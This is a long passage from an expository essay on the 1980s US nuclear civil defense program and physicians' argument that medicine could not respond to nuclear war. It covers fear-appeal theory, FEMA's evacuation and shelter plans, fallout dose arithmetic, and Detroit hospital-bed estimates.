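# Civil defense promises and the physicians' "no medical response" message in the 1980s nuclear debate

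## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

In the early 1980s, Americans received opposite advice about nuclear war. The federal government urged them to prepare by learning where they would go, storing food and water, and digging a shelter if they had nothing better nearby. A growing number of physicians answered that preparation would achieve almost nothing and that citizens should work to prevent the war instead. The government's measures were called civil defense, a term that covers anything a state does to protect civilians from attack and that in these years meant mainly evacuation and shelter. The two sides disagreed about casualties and hospital beds and also, though they usually did not put it this way, about what people do once they believe they cannot protect themselves.

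The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which ran civil defense, published its advice to households in the booklet *Protection in the Nuclear Age* (1985). The booklet came out later than the physicians' main statements, but it gives the official instructions in full. If a crisis threatened to end in attack, the authorities might advise people in likely target areas, generally metropolitan areas of 50,000 or more, to leave for safer places, a plan known as crisis relocation. The packing list includes baby formula, shaving articles, and a pick axe and shovel for building a shelter. A family with no basement or crawl space could, as a last resort, dig a trench along the side of the house, hollow out a space under the floor slab and pile heavy material on the slab above. FEMA acknowledged that most people within a few miles of an explosion would die or suffer serious injury. Its advice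 was for the millions farther away, whose main danger would be fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after a blast. For them, FEMA wrote, "any protection, although temporary, is better than none."

Three years earlier, in *The Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents and Nuclear War* (1982), the American College of Physicians, a professional society of internists, had called medical disaster planning for nuclear war "futile" and prevention "the only reasonable medical response". The College did not oppose preparedness in general, and in the same paper it asked doctors to train for reactor accidents like the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

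A reader could accept both documents. FEMA held that people outside the blast zones could survive fallout, while the College held that medicine could not treat the mass of the injured, so prevention was the only remedy. The College's claim is the narrow form of the no-medical-response message. Other physicians went further. In February 1980, Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), the American group at the center of the campaign, told the US and Soviet leaders that there was no effective civil defense at all (Webbe, 1980, *Physicians chart A-war's horrors*). A month later, sixty physicians sent the two leaders a message explaining why. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets, unlike US, prepare civil populace for nuclear war*, they argued that blast, heat and radiation would reach people in shelters, and that fallout would reach people who had evacuated. This wider claim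 contradicts FEMA, and it matters more for motivation because, if it is true, the protection the government was offering households would not work.

### From drills to apathy and back

Congress had written civil defense into law in 1950. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes the evacuation plans, sirens, school air-raid drills and films on surviving an attack that followed over the next decade. In 1961 President Kennedy went on television to urge a national shelter program, and he spoke again, in more alarming terms, during the confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin. The public responded with panicky requests for information, and the administration distributed thirty-five million copies of a hastily written booklet. *Medical profession and nuclear war*, a social history in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, reports that medical professional bodies helped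 with civil defense planning in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

PSR grew out of a different worry, the fallout from weapons tests. *The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility* (Alexander, 2013) is a participant's account. In March 1961 the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker spoke at a house in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The cardiologist Bernard Lown said as he left that this was the doctors' responsibility, and a few days later a small group began meeting in his living room. In May 1962 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed the group's articles on what a thermonuclear attack would do to Boston and its doctors. The editor, Joseph Garland, overruled strong opposition from the editorial board, which considered nuclear weapons a political subject. PSR went on to lecture on what Alexander calls the medical model, the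 argument that prevention was the only effective intervention because nuclear war had no treatment.

After the articles appeared, the Defense Department asked their authors to help define the medical problems of an attack. The American College of Physicians recalled twenty years later that many physicians and medical organizations had become active in civil defense programs after reading the articles. The profession therefore did not immediately turn against civil defense, and people who heard the no-medical-response message could evidently become more willing to prepare.

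Public concern about nuclear war fell quickly after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere. In polls Boyer collects, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1965. Boyer attributes the change partly to the treaty, partly to a comforting theory of deterrence and partly to Vietnam, which occupied the peace groups. PSR shrank until it had little left but its nonprofit status.

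Fear of nuclear war returned around 1979. The second treaty limiting strategic arms, SALT II, went unratified. In August 1980 the Carter administration leaked Presidential Directive 59, which emphasized striking Soviet command posts and leadership bunkers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War-Fighting Plans Surface* followed the episode closely. Lown saw the directive as an acceptance of limited nuclear war, as he explained the next spring in The Harvard Crimson's *Prevention When There Is No Cure*. Civil defense also revived, from a low base. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1980 that the United States was spending 45 cents a person each year, against estimates of $7 to $35 in the Soviet Union. By 1984, when Congress's auditors reviewed the program in GAO's *Civil Defense*, FEMA had a seven-year plan to revitalize it. According to *Medical profession and nuclear war*,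 the renewed planning itself stirred up medical opposition.

Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician working in Boston, had revived PSR in 1978 with several of its old members. Its February 1980 symposium at Harvard drew an estimated 700 doctors and students. Howard Hiatt, dean of the Harvard School of Public Health, told the audience that treatment would be futile and "the only recourse is prevention", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Experts Urge Nuclear Weapon Control*. Proposals from the meeting included a popular movement against nuclear weapons, modeled on the Vietnam protests. Later in 1980, Lown, the Soviet cardiologist Eugene Chazov and a few colleagues founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation with members on both sides of the Cold War. Seventy-three physicians from twelve countries attended its first congress, at Airlie, Virginia,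 in March 1981.

### Kinds of efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to move people to act against it. FEMA's booklet and Hiatt's description of a 20-megaton bomb falling on Boston are both fear appeals. Psychologists who study these messages have found it useful to ask what the audience believes about its own power to act, and they call this belief "efficacy". The word covers several different beliefs, and the differences matter here.

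Suppose the pipes under a street leach lead into the drinking water. A resident who trusts the filter on her kitchen tap has protective efficacy, the belief that one can do something to protect oneself or one's family if the threat arrives. If she also thinks letters and votes can make the town council replace the pipes, she has political efficacy, the belief that citizens' political action, her own included, can change what governments do. Her neighbors might prefer to pay jointly for a new water main without the council. Those who expect the group to keep cooperating until the work is done have collective efficacy, the belief that a group acting together can achieve its goal.

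A person can hold any of these beliefs without the others. The resident may trust her filter but expect nothing from the council. If she then learns that the filter does nothing against lead, she loses her protective efficacy, and it is not obvious whether she will go to the next council meeting or stop reading about lead.

Political and collective efficacy overlap in a disarmament campaign, since a supporter has to believe both that the campaign will hold together and that the government will give way. But a message can express one without the other. Lown's letter in IPPNW's *Proceedings of the First Congress* (1981) expresses faith that "what humanity creates, humanity can control". This is collective efficacy at the scale of all humanity, but it gives someone deciding whether to write to a senator little reason to think the government will respond.

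### What the theories of fear appeals predict

The main psychological theories deal with the filter and barely cover the council. They developed from work on smoking, diet and similar habits, where the person who hears the warning can also remove the danger.

Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, explains a person's intention to act through a few judgments. Two are about how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect the person (vulnerability). Two more are about whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether the person can carry it out (self-efficacy). These last two are together called protective efficacy here. All four raise the motivation to act, while the expense and trouble of acting lower it. For a family reading the FEMA booklet, response efficacy is whether earth overhead would stop enough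 radiation, and self-efficacy is whether two adults, one perhaps with a bad back, could move that much earth in time. The trouble might be leaving a job and a house because of a crisis that could still pass.

Self-efficacy was a late addition to protection motivation theory. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, tested it on 153 undergraduate smokers, who read invented essays about the consequences of smoking. The essays varied how probable and how serious the harm was, how well quitting would reduce the risk, and how capable the reader was of controlling the habit. Smokers reported a stronger intention to quit when the harm was more probable and when quitting was more effective. Self-efficacy influenced intentions directly and also changed the effects of these two factors, so a high probability of harm affected smokers who felt able to quit differently from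 those who did not. The study measured stated intentions after one reading, and it concerned a danger that a smoker can largely escape alone.

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, describes in more detail what happens when efficacy is low. In this model, people first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious and close, they become afraid and then judge their efficacy, and their response depends on the balance between the two judgments. If they believe they can deal with the danger, they set about doing so, which Witte called danger control. If they believe they can't, they manage their fear instead by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the messenger, which Witte called fear control. In the older theory, weak efficacy mostly means weak motivation, whereas in Witte's model a frightening message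 with no usable remedy can backfire, and making the message more frightening worsens the effect.

The evidence for this is mixed. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, cite one meta-analysis in which fear appeals had a modest positive effect on average, about 0.29 of a standard deviation, and three others that support telling people how to cope. In their own experiment, they gave 230 adults in Mexico and Chile a Red Cross course on chronic disease, either with the threat alone or with coping advice before or after it, and found no significant differences between the three versions. As Witte's model predicts, people who felt more capable intended more change, and people who suppressed thoughts of the threat intended less. But contrary to the model, those who felt more capable also showed more denial. The model's prediction about low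 efficacy is best treated as a serious hypothesis that sometimes fails.

### Why the physicians' message looks like a mistake

The physicians' message seems well suited to producing fear control. IPPNW conveyed severity with a scenario of all-out war in the mid-1980s in which more than 200 million people die at once and 60 million are injured. Nearly everyone was vulnerable. The physicians also denied protective efficacy outright, stating that civil defense could not alter the death and devastation "to any appreciable extent". People who believed all this had every reason to be terrified and could do nothing useful at home, so under Witte's model many of them should have stopped listening.

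The physicians were working before the 1992 model, but they knew the danger. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who spoke at the Harvard symposium, used the term "psychic numbing" for shutting out feeling about a threat too terrible to face. The Airlie congress put avoidance first in its list of the mental defenses that make nuclear war more likely, explaining that the problem seems too big, people leave it to experts, and "we become numbed and turn away". The same physicians still went on describing the catastrophe and rejecting shelters as protection.

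But the public was not numb in the early 1980s. Lown's 2008 memoir, *Prescription for Survival*, describes city councils and state legislatures taking up the nuclear freeze (the proposal that both superpowers halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons) and a crowd of almost a million in New York in the summer of 1982. This activism does not easily fit a simple reading of the model, but it hardly shows that the physicians were right. Directive 59 and the talk of fighting a nuclear war were also frightening people at the time, and the marchers may never have had faith in shelters.

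The message can also be reconciled with the model. Efficacy in these theories refers to a recommended action, and the physicians recommended prevention rather than shelters because, in the words of Lown's letter, "only an aroused and informed citizenry can change the course of events." A listener who believed this had a remedy and, according to the model, should have moved to danger control. But a citizen who signs a petition removes almost none of the danger by her own act, unlike a smoker who quits and removes most of it, and whether the petition works depends on millions of strangers and two governments. Rogers's and Witte's theories, as usually stated, do not treat political or collective efficacy separately, so they cannot settle whether belief in the petition can substitute for belief in the shelter.

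The question is whether weakening people's belief that they can protect themselves strengthens their belief that they can influence policy, or only leaves them feeling helpless. If people have a certain amount of worry to act on, losing faith in shelters might push them toward politics. Helplessness could just as easily spread, so that someone who has given up on the shelter gives up on Congress too. Or the two beliefs may have little to do with each other, in which case the physicians won over people who already thought politics could work, and the attack on civil defense made no difference.

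Officials in Washington had faced the same uncertainty in December 1959, when the film *On the Beach* showed the last Australians choosing suicide as the fallout approached. Boyer found two reactions in the Eisenhower papers. Leo Hoegh, the civil defense director, complained to the cabinet that the film undermined preparedness by producing "a feeling of utter hopelessness". The State Department and the US Information Agency worried that its emotional appeal for banning nuclear weapons might lead audiences toward "radical solutions". Hoegh expected viewers to stop preparing, while the diplomats expected some of them to demand a ban. Both could have been right, even about the same viewer, but only the second response from audiences was useful to the physicians.

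## What the government told people they could do to survive

Crisis relocation relied mostly on distance. FEMA expected days or weeks of rising tension before an attack and planned to use that time to move most of the urban population into the countryside. Families were to leave when officials advised it, bring two weeks' supplies, and take shelter under enough earth to stop most of the fallout's radiation before it came down.

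### From the warning to the shelter

*President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982) is one of the fullest short accounts of the evacuation plan, though it is hostile to the plan. It came from the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group that opposed what it considered excessive military spending. According to the Center, 150 million people would leave about 400 risk areas. These were the areas around 63 important military sites and some 330 other places with military or industrial installations or at least 50,000 inhabitants. The evacuees would go to about 2,000 host areas, mostly small rural towns, at least 50 miles away. FEMA put the number of evacuees at 145 million in a March 1982 statement, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Defense and the Effects of Nuclear War*, a packet for people who wrote in asking about the program.

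People first had to notice the crisis. FEMA told families who lived out of earshot of a siren to keep a "warning watch", taking turns at the radio or television around the clock. While there was time, they should fill the car's tank, lock up the house, put important papers in a metal container such as a tackle box, and set aside two weeks of food and water. If officials then advised evacuation, people should follow local instructions, which FEMA hoped to print in telephone directories. A wavering siren meant an attack was already on its way, and anyone who heard it should go straight to the nearest shelter.

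Most people would evacuate in their own cars. In Washington, according to TIME's *Dig a Hole*, drivers with odd-numbered license plates were supposed to wait until those with even-numbered plates had left. In *Candidate U.S. Civil Defense Programs*, Sullivan, Heller and Aldridge (1978) estimated that 60 to 70 percent of the people in risk areas could get out within a day and more than 95 percent within three, though New York would need about half a day more. They worked for the System Planning Corporation, which FEMA's predecessor in the Pentagon had hired to compare possible programs.

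FEMA expected to find about 1.5 million buildings in the host areas that could serve as fallout shelters. Work crews would "upgrade" them by heaping earth against the walls and onto the roofs with bulldozers, shovels and buckets. The tens of millions of people still without a place would build expedient shelters, improvised in hours or days from earth, doors, logs or existing buildings. Newspapers would print the designs as the crisis worsened. According to the Center, a typical shelter needed three to five people, each working six to 18 hours.

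FEMA's booklet has plans for trench shelters roofed with doors or logs. For a house with a basement, it recommends putting a sturdy table in the deepest corner, piling as much heavy material on top as the table can hold, and stacking more around the sides. Four inches of concrete, seven inches of earth, and 14 inches of books or magazines all provide the same shielding. People would stay in the shelter for anything from a few days to two weeks, or somewhat longer in limited areas, on at least a quart of water a day and about half their usual food. Most would have no way to measure radiation, so they would wait for the local government to announce over the radio that they could come out.

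Around four million essential workers, including police and the operators of industries that could not shut down, would move with their families to the closer host areas and commute in two shifts to the evacuated cities.

The best-known summary of the government's advice came from Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense who had earlier planned missiles at Boeing. In an interview with the Los Angeles Times, Jones recommended digging a hole, covering it with a couple of doors, and piling three feet of dirt on top. "Everyone's going to make it if there are enough ..." he said. TIME reported that the remark caused an uproar and that when a Senate subcommittee summoned Jones to explain it, the Pentagon sent another official, Richard Perle, instead.

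The shelter design was standard. Sullivan and colleagues cited field tests in which an average family built an expedient shelter within hours, with enough cover to cut the radiation dose by a factor of more than 300. But the word "everyone" was Jones's own, since FEMA's best case still left about a fifth of the population dead. Jones had also taken part in the 1977 workshops that fed into their study, where a panel of social scientists warned against making expedient shelters a major part of the program because they might not inspire public confidence.

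The same panel wanted civil defense to ask little of the public day to day, and the Center likewise concluded that FEMA needed only "passive acceptance" in peacetime. A family that accepted FEMA's advice could store some food and locate the nearest shelter, but most of its protection depended on officials' plans and on digging it would do in the last week before an attack. Its confidence that these measures would protect it therefore depended largely on trusting the officials, and an outsider who criticized the plans could destroy that confidence.

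### Saving lives and supporting deterrence

President Carter set civil defense policy in Presidential Directive 41 (PD-41), which he signed in September 1978. Representative Ike Skelton of Missouri, who led the program's supporters in the House, summarized the policy in an October 1981 debate that the Congressional Research Service reprinted. By his summary, civil defense was meant to help more Americans and their leaders survive a nuclear attack, and so strengthen deterrence and make it harder for the Soviet Union to coerce the United States in a crisis. Carter also wanted the same preparations to help in floods and other peacetime disasters, which made it easier to win support from states and towns.

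In March 1982 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 26 (NSDD-26) and proposed a seven-year program costing $4.2 billion. The first installment was $252 million, about $1.10 per person, and Congress cut it heavily. The Center regarded the directive as a large departure from Carter's. Carter had said that an improved program would not change the country's reliance on nuclear forces for deterrence, whereas Reagan's directive had civil defense "complement" those forces. The Center saw this as making civil defense part of a strategy for fighting and winning a nuclear war. But the Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984), a policy paper by Brian Green supporting the program, lists the directive's four objectives as deterrence, resistance to coercion, the survival of a substantial part of the population, and readiness for peacetime disasters. All four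 were recognizably present in Carter's PD-41, so the aims changed less than the money and rhetoric did.

The worry about coercion was that civil defense could matter even if nobody fired a missile. Representative Kramer of Colorado described to the House a confrontation that a future president might face. The Soviet Union carries out its civil defense plan, which would take about four days, and then issues an ultimatum. By the figures Kramer had heard, a nuclear exchange at that point could kill up to 150 million Americans but only about 15 million Soviet citizens. Kramer said he did not know what he would do in the president's place.

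Saving lives and deterring an attack call for somewhat different programs. An evacuation has to work to save lives, but it can deter an attack if Soviet planners merely think it might work. Officials speaking for the program usually offered both aims at once, although a householder deciding whether to believe in the shelter had reason to care only about saving lives.

### Where the survival figures came from

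People on both sides of the argument often repeated FEMA's figure that crisis relocation could save 80 percent of Americans. In its March 1982 statement, the agency expected 40 percent of the population to survive a large-scale attack under the existing program, and said a program built around relocation might save "up to twice as many". Representative Hughes had used the 80 percent figure in the October 1981 debate, crediting FEMA's data, and added that the relocation program would save about 90 million more people than the existing one and cost $1.8 billion more, or $20 a life.

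The 80 percent figure cannot be traced to a single calculation. On the same day, Representative Mitchell of New York put the figure at up to 85 percent, or up to two-thirds if the Soviet Union aimed at the population, and attributed this estimate to an interagency study under the National Security Council. Mitchell was arguing for a program that he traced to the System Planning Corporation's workshops, and the study by Sullivan and colleagues is the closest to a published basis for all these numbers.

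They assumed a Soviet first strike in the mid-1980s on American forces, industry and population, using nearly the whole intercontinental arsenal that analysts expected the Soviet Union to have by then. Every weapon would explode at ground level, which produces the most fallout. On the American side they assumed at least a week of preparation between the president's decision to get ready and the order to evacuate or take shelter, and then time to carry out the evacuation. Four-fifths of the people in risk areas would leave. Of the rest, 6 percent of the population would be key workers and 14 percent would refuse to go or be unable to. (This other 80 percent, the share who leave, is easy to confuse with the share who live.)

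Sullivan and colleagues estimated that 20 percent of Americans would survive with no civil defense. The existing program raised that to about 30 percent, a rough midpoint that officials chose, and making the best use of existing shelters in the cities raised it to 38 percent. Moving people to farms and hamlets with some fallout protection raised survival to 87 percent, or 71 percent if the Soviet Union knew the relocation plans and targeted the evacuees. FEMA's 40 percent starting point is therefore closer to their estimate for well-prepared city shelters than to their estimate for the existing program.

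Sullivan and colleagues report that Boeing had reached similar results in 1977. In one case, the United States strikes first and the Soviet Union retaliates against American industry with all its surviving weapons. As many as 70 percent of Americans die without evacuation, and 13 percent die with it. In another case, the retaliation is designed to maximize deaths from fallout. About 30 percent die with full evacuation but no shelters at the destination, and 13 percent die if expedient shelters are added.

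These studies agree that getting away from a nuclear explosion greatly improves a person's chances. They are much weaker evidence that people would get away. The week of warning and the four-fifths who leave are assumptions of the study, not results. Sullivan and colleagues also mention preliminary findings that relocation could lose as much as half its effectiveness without supporting systems such as shelters, water, radiation monitoring and communications. The 80 percent estimate assumed that the country had built those systems and would get a week of warning.

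*Survival of the Relocated Population of the U.S. After a Nuclear Attack*, a 1976 Oak Ridge National Laboratory study by Haaland, Chester and Wigner, considered whether people who survived an attack of 6,559 megatons could go on living. (A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.) It assumed that relocation had succeeded and that everyone who had moved had adequate fallout shelter. It concluded that the survivors could go on living, provided that grain moved quickly. The country had enough grain in storage, but shipments to some regions would have to start within two or three weeks to prevent large-scale starvation. The attack would knock out about 80 percent of oil refining capacity and nearly all pipelines, but enough diesel fuel and gasoline would survive in tanks. Moving the grain would take less than 2 percent of the railroads' 1970 capacity or less than 6 percent of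 the trucks'. An attack in June, when crops are most vulnerable, could reduce the harvest by a third to a half.

All of this required a strong federal government that kept working throughout. The transport figures are encouraging because they show there would be enough trucks, but they don't show that anyone could send them to the right places.

### What a fallout shelter does

Planners took a hole with doors over it seriously as a shelter because fallout radiation weakens quickly. Under the "seven-ten" rule that FEMA taught the public, the radiation rate drops to about a tenth every time the hours since the explosion multiply by seven. A rate of 1,000 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) an hour, measured one hour after the explosion, falls to 100 after seven hours and 10 after two days. Mathematically, the rate is proportional to time raised to the power −1.2.

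As an illustration, suppose fallout has reached a town within an hour and the rate at that moment is 1,000 roentgens an hour. At hour *t* the rate is 1,000 × *t*^(−1.2). Adding up the exposure from the first hour to the end of the second week, which is hour 336, gives

1,000 × (1 − 336^(−0.2)) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 3,400 roentgens.

Someone who stayed in the open would receive about two-thirds of that dose by the end of the first day. According to FEMA, people exposed to several thousand roentgens die within hours or days.

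The protection factor of a shelter is the dose a person would receive in the open divided by the dose received inside. With a protection factor of 40, the person in this example receives about 86 roentgens over the two weeks. In FEMA's table, fewer than half of the people exposed to that dose feel sick within a day, and fewer than one in 20 need medical care. With a factor of 10, the dose is about 340 roentgens. Most people at that level need medical care, although FEMA expected more than half to survive without it. With a factor of 300, like that of the field-test shelters, the dose is about 11 roentgens.

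If a family faces only fallout, a good improvised shelter can reduce the effect from certain death to mild illness or none. This case makes it hard to defend the physicians' wider claim that there was no effective civil defense.

But the shelter has to be ready in time. FEMA warned that fallout could arrive within 15 to 30 minutes near an explosion, though it might take five to ten hours or more to travel 100 to 200 miles. In the example, anyone who stood outside between the second and third hours to finish the roof would receive about 340 roentgens, four times the dose from two weeks in a shelter with a protection factor of 40. The example is also pessimistic because fallout that arrives later has already lost much of its strength. If the same material arrived after five hours, the two-week dose in the open would be about 2,060 roentgens, still fatal.

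The calculation also leaves out blast and fire, either of which could destroy the shelter, as well as food, water and disease. Sullivan and colleagues omitted fire from their survival estimates too, though they thought it would kill perhaps 1 to 4 percent of the people in burning areas. They left out epidemics and other later effects because they thought that, with proper planning, these would cause few deaths compared with the immediate toll. Exposure continues after two weeks. The rate in the example is then a little under 1 roentgen an hour, so a day outdoors adds about 20 roentgens. By the same formula, someone who spent the whole next year outdoors would receive about 750 more.

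### Objections from the road and the field

The first problem on the Center's list was timing. It thought that some areas would need at least three days to empty and large cities at least a week. An attack during the evacuation might kill more people than if everyone had stayed at home. If no attack came for several weeks, the evacuees would strain the host areas' limited resources. Planners answered with the faster estimates given above and argued that there would be warning before a war. Heritage Foundation analyst Green called a surprise attack on American cities the least plausible case, since the tensions leading up to a real attack would allow days or even weeks for an orderly departure. Sullivan and colleagues accepted that a program based on relocation could not cope with a surprise attack.

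Materials were also a problem. The Center for Defense Information calculated that 2,000 log-covered shelters, enough for 10,000 people, could take 300,000 to 500,000 logs, and that a family of four could not fit most of the recommended supplies into its car. Bad weather would make everything harder. For digging in frozen ground, Sullivan and colleagues pointed to Soviet research on thawing soil with burners, electric heaters and explosives, methods of little use to a family with only a pick axe.

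Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, thought evacuation was pointless because the Soviet Union could change its targets. In a 1979 debate in the magazine *Worldview*, also part of the Congressional Research Service's packet, he argued that evacuation would change only the place where people died. Sullivan and colleagues replied that more than 80 percent of the population would survive the blast of even 14,000 one-megaton weapons if evacuees and residents of smaller cities spread out evenly over the country's farmland, with expedient shelters strong enough to resist some blast. But if the evacuees all went to cities and towns of 1,000 to 50,000 people, survival dropped sharply as the attacker targeted more of those places. FEMA's host areas were mostly small towns, so this good defense of spreading people across farmland did not quite apply to its plan.

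Critics and planners disagreed most about how people would behave. Morgenthau imagined evacuees from Boston and Hartford arriving at the same refuge and fighting over it. TIME thought the license-plate scheme for Washington defied human nature. The planners believed the evidence supported them. FEMA concluded from peacetime disasters and the Second World War that most people follow official instructions that are understandable and make sense as a way to survive. The social scientists who advised Sullivan and colleagues expected 10 to 30 percent of people in risk areas to leave before anyone told them to. Green cited a FEMA press release on a 1982 Gallup poll in which 71 percent said they would probably follow a relocation plan if local officials instructed them to.

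The most direct evidence came from Brigham Young University in Utah, which had studied relocation for eleven years. *Emergency Preparedness*, a family handbook that Christiansen and Blake (1982) wrote for FEMA, reports field tests in western Colorado of a plan to house evacuees in private homes. Christiansen and Blake found the procedures workable. Most people whose houses were suitable as shelters were willing to share them in a major crisis, and enough people volunteered to make the plan work. Surveys at other universities had similar results. Hosts worried most that they did not know how to feed, manage and care for the strangers who might arrive, and the handbook was meant to teach them. It also notes that about three-quarters of evacuees find private housing after most Gulf coast hurricanes.

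In a test, Colorado householders agreed to share food and air with strangers for up to two weeks. This is good evidence that people would not turn on one another, at least on the first evening, but nobody in the test was short of food or air. People do take in strangers after hurricanes, but a hurricane leaves the rest of the country intact, and its victims expect to go home soon. According to the Center, FEMA acknowledged that key workers without high-quality blast shelters would probably stay in the host areas with their families rather than commute into the risk areas.

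### Whether civil defense makes war likelier

The program's opponents also argued that evacuation would help bring on the attack it was meant to protect people from, even if the evacuation and shelters worked as planned. Morgenthau thought that emptying the cities would lead the Soviet Union to expect a nuclear war. Neither side could then risk waiting for the other to finish, so evacuation would be "tantamount to an Act of War." In the same debate, the theologian John Bennett compared evacuation to the Athenians rebuilding their walls after the Persian wars. Walls are defensive, but the Athenians took great pains to hide the work from Sparta. Bennett also worried that reassuring official explanations might accustom Americans to the idea that the country and its free institutions could survive a nuclear war.

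Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, replied that the ability to evacuate would add to deterrence, which he considered its main purpose. Others defended civil defense as part of a limited nuclear war. In January 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had announced plans for more accurate missiles, and his department raised the possibility of a war in which each side struck the other's weapons while civil defense kept civilian deaths low. In *Civil defense in limited war* (Broyles, Wigner and Drell, 1976), the physicists Arthur Broyles and Eugene Wigner argued for civil defense against Sidney Drell. Wigner, who had co-written the Oak Ridge study, had already dismissed the opposing doctrine in the title of a 1970 article, "The Myth of Assured Destruction".

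Under the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, peace depends on each side's ability to destroy the other's society in retaliation, so protecting one's own population looks like preparation for striking first. The case for civil defense is much stronger if a war might end without destroying whole societies. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that an attack on strategic military targets alone would kill less than 5 percent of the American population if people relocated or even just made the best use of existing shelters.

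Green gave the most complete answer in the Heritage paper. He argued that civil defense threatens no one and that Soviet leaders had never accepted the American theory of mutual vulnerability. Soviet military doctrine, he wrote, aimed at destroying weapons and limiting damage at home more than at killing American civilians, so Soviet leaders would have little reason to rush an attack to catch people before they could evacuate. By his reasoning, the large Soviet program was the destabilizing one, and a comparable American program would restore the balance. Perle told the senators more simply that preparing for an attack did not mean the government was doing less to prevent one.

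Nitze and Morgenthau disagreed partly because they were discussing different things. Nitze was mainly defending having an evacuation plan, which is not very alarming in itself. Morgenthau was describing the evacuation, when 150 million people would get into their cars. The planners' own reasoning supports him on this. FEMA was confident of getting enough warning partly because it believed the Soviet Union would have to evacuate its own cities before attacking, and an American president would take that as a sign that war was near. Soviet leaders would probably have taken an American evacuation the same way. Nobody could test whether they would then attack or back down, so both sides relied on their general views about the Soviet Union.

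Some officials also wanted to reduce public fear for its own sake. The Center quoted Eugene Rostow, director of the government's arms control agency, who blamed the fear of nuclear war for "absolutely defeatist, suicidal policies" of withdrawal from the world. The Center concluded that the administration wanted to prepare people to survive a nuclear war so that they would dread it less. Rostow's remark alone does not prove that this was the program's purpose, but it suggests that at least some people in Washington shared the physicians' assumption that citizens' beliefs about their own survival would affect the policies they supported.

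### How much of it existed

Most of the argument was about a program the country did not yet have. Yoshpe (1981), in *Our Missing Shield*, a history commissioned by the government's civil defense agency, concluded that three decades of effort had produced only a "marginal" program. He mainly blamed the indifference of presidents and Congress, and did not expect an adequate program before 2000.

*The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), by Congress's auditing agency, GAO, reported that by the end of fiscal year 1983 officials had completed 1,489 of the 3,135 initial relocation plans FEMA needed, or 47 percent. In March 1982 FEMA had told the public to expect about 56 percent by then. The initial plans covered only moving people and receiving them at their destinations. No area had an enhanced plan, which would keep the police, fire service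 and food industry working so that evacuees could survive. FEMA had started with areas near strategic military bases, since these were almost certain to be hit first, and had given little emphasis to the major cities, where GAO thought relocation could save the most lives. Few local governments had rejected relocation outright, but most had done little to work out the procedures that would make a plan usable. GAO did not judge whether FEMA's assumptions about warning or survival were sound.

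The supporting systems were in worse condition. In 1983 FEMA had no funds for marking, stocking or ventilating shelters, or for its program to give the public emergency instructions. The old shelter signs and supplies had decayed until they were of little use. Of 3,063 emergency operating centers, the protected posts from which local officials would direct an evacuation, 2,713 fell short of FEMA's standards. The auditors visited 11 of the 607 radio and television stations that were supposed to keep broadcasting after an attack and found deficiencies at all 11. The system depended on radio to let people know when it was safe to come out of shelter. The $4.2 billion plan did not include protection for essential workers and industry, and adding it could more than double the cost.

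These findings matter for the 80 percent figure because Sullivan and colleagues had warned that relocation without supporting systems might lose up to half its effectiveness, and in 1984 the country had few working systems and fewer than half the plans. GAO suggested that FEMA complete every part of the program in a few representative risk and host areas, both to show local governments that it could work and to identify problems.

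## Why physicians said medicine could not respond

PSR's physicians would have objected to crisis relocation even if FEMA had finished every plan. They were thinking about the people who would survive the explosions with burns, crushed limbs or radiation sickness, and they asked who would treat them. Their argument has five steps:

1. A nuclear attack would injure far more people than any medical system could treat (medical).
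2. The explosions would also kill or disable much of the medical staff and destroy hospitals and supplies (medical).
3. The injured therefore could not get adequate treatment (medical).
4. What medicine cannot treat, it has to prevent (a maxim of public health).
5. Physicians therefore have to work to prevent nuclear war (political).

Anyone can check the physicians' claims about treatment against casualty estimates, bed counts and what surgeons know about burns. Their call to prevent nuclear war is harder to check, because doctors have no special knowledge of whether a treaty or a larger arsenal makes war less likely, and the medical part of their argument does not help to choose between them.

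### Detroit's hospital beds

The American College of Physicians took its main figures from the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for Congress. In the study's Detroit example, a one-megaton bomb explodes at ground level in the city, destroys property over 70 square miles, kills 250,000 people and injures 500,000.

Detroit and its suburbs had 63 hospitals with about 18,000 beds. The explosion would destroy 55 percent of the beds and severely damage another 15 percent, which leaves

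18,000 × (1 − 0.55 − 0.15) = 5,400.

The Office rounded this to 5,000 beds, so the College wrote that hospitals could take only 1 percent of the 500,000 people injured.

The real share could be lower, because hospital beds are usually occupied. Herbert Abrams, a radiologist who had been at the Airlie congress, put the average occupancy of American community hospitals at 73 percent. In *Medical Supply and Demand in a Post-Nuclear-War World*, Abrams (1986) assumed that hospitals in a crisis would cut this to 20 percent by sending home all but the sickest patients. That would free 4,000 of Detroit's 5,000 beds, or one for every 125 injured people. At normal occupancy only 1,350 would be free, or one for every 370. But many of the injured could manage without a bed. If 55 percent needed one, the share Abrams used, the 5,000 beds would hold just under 2 percent of those who did.

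Even if the bomb spared every hospital in Detroit and all 18,000 beds were empty, they would hold only 3.6 percent of the half million injured. The destruction of hospitals would make the shortage of care worse, but its main cause would be the number of injured.

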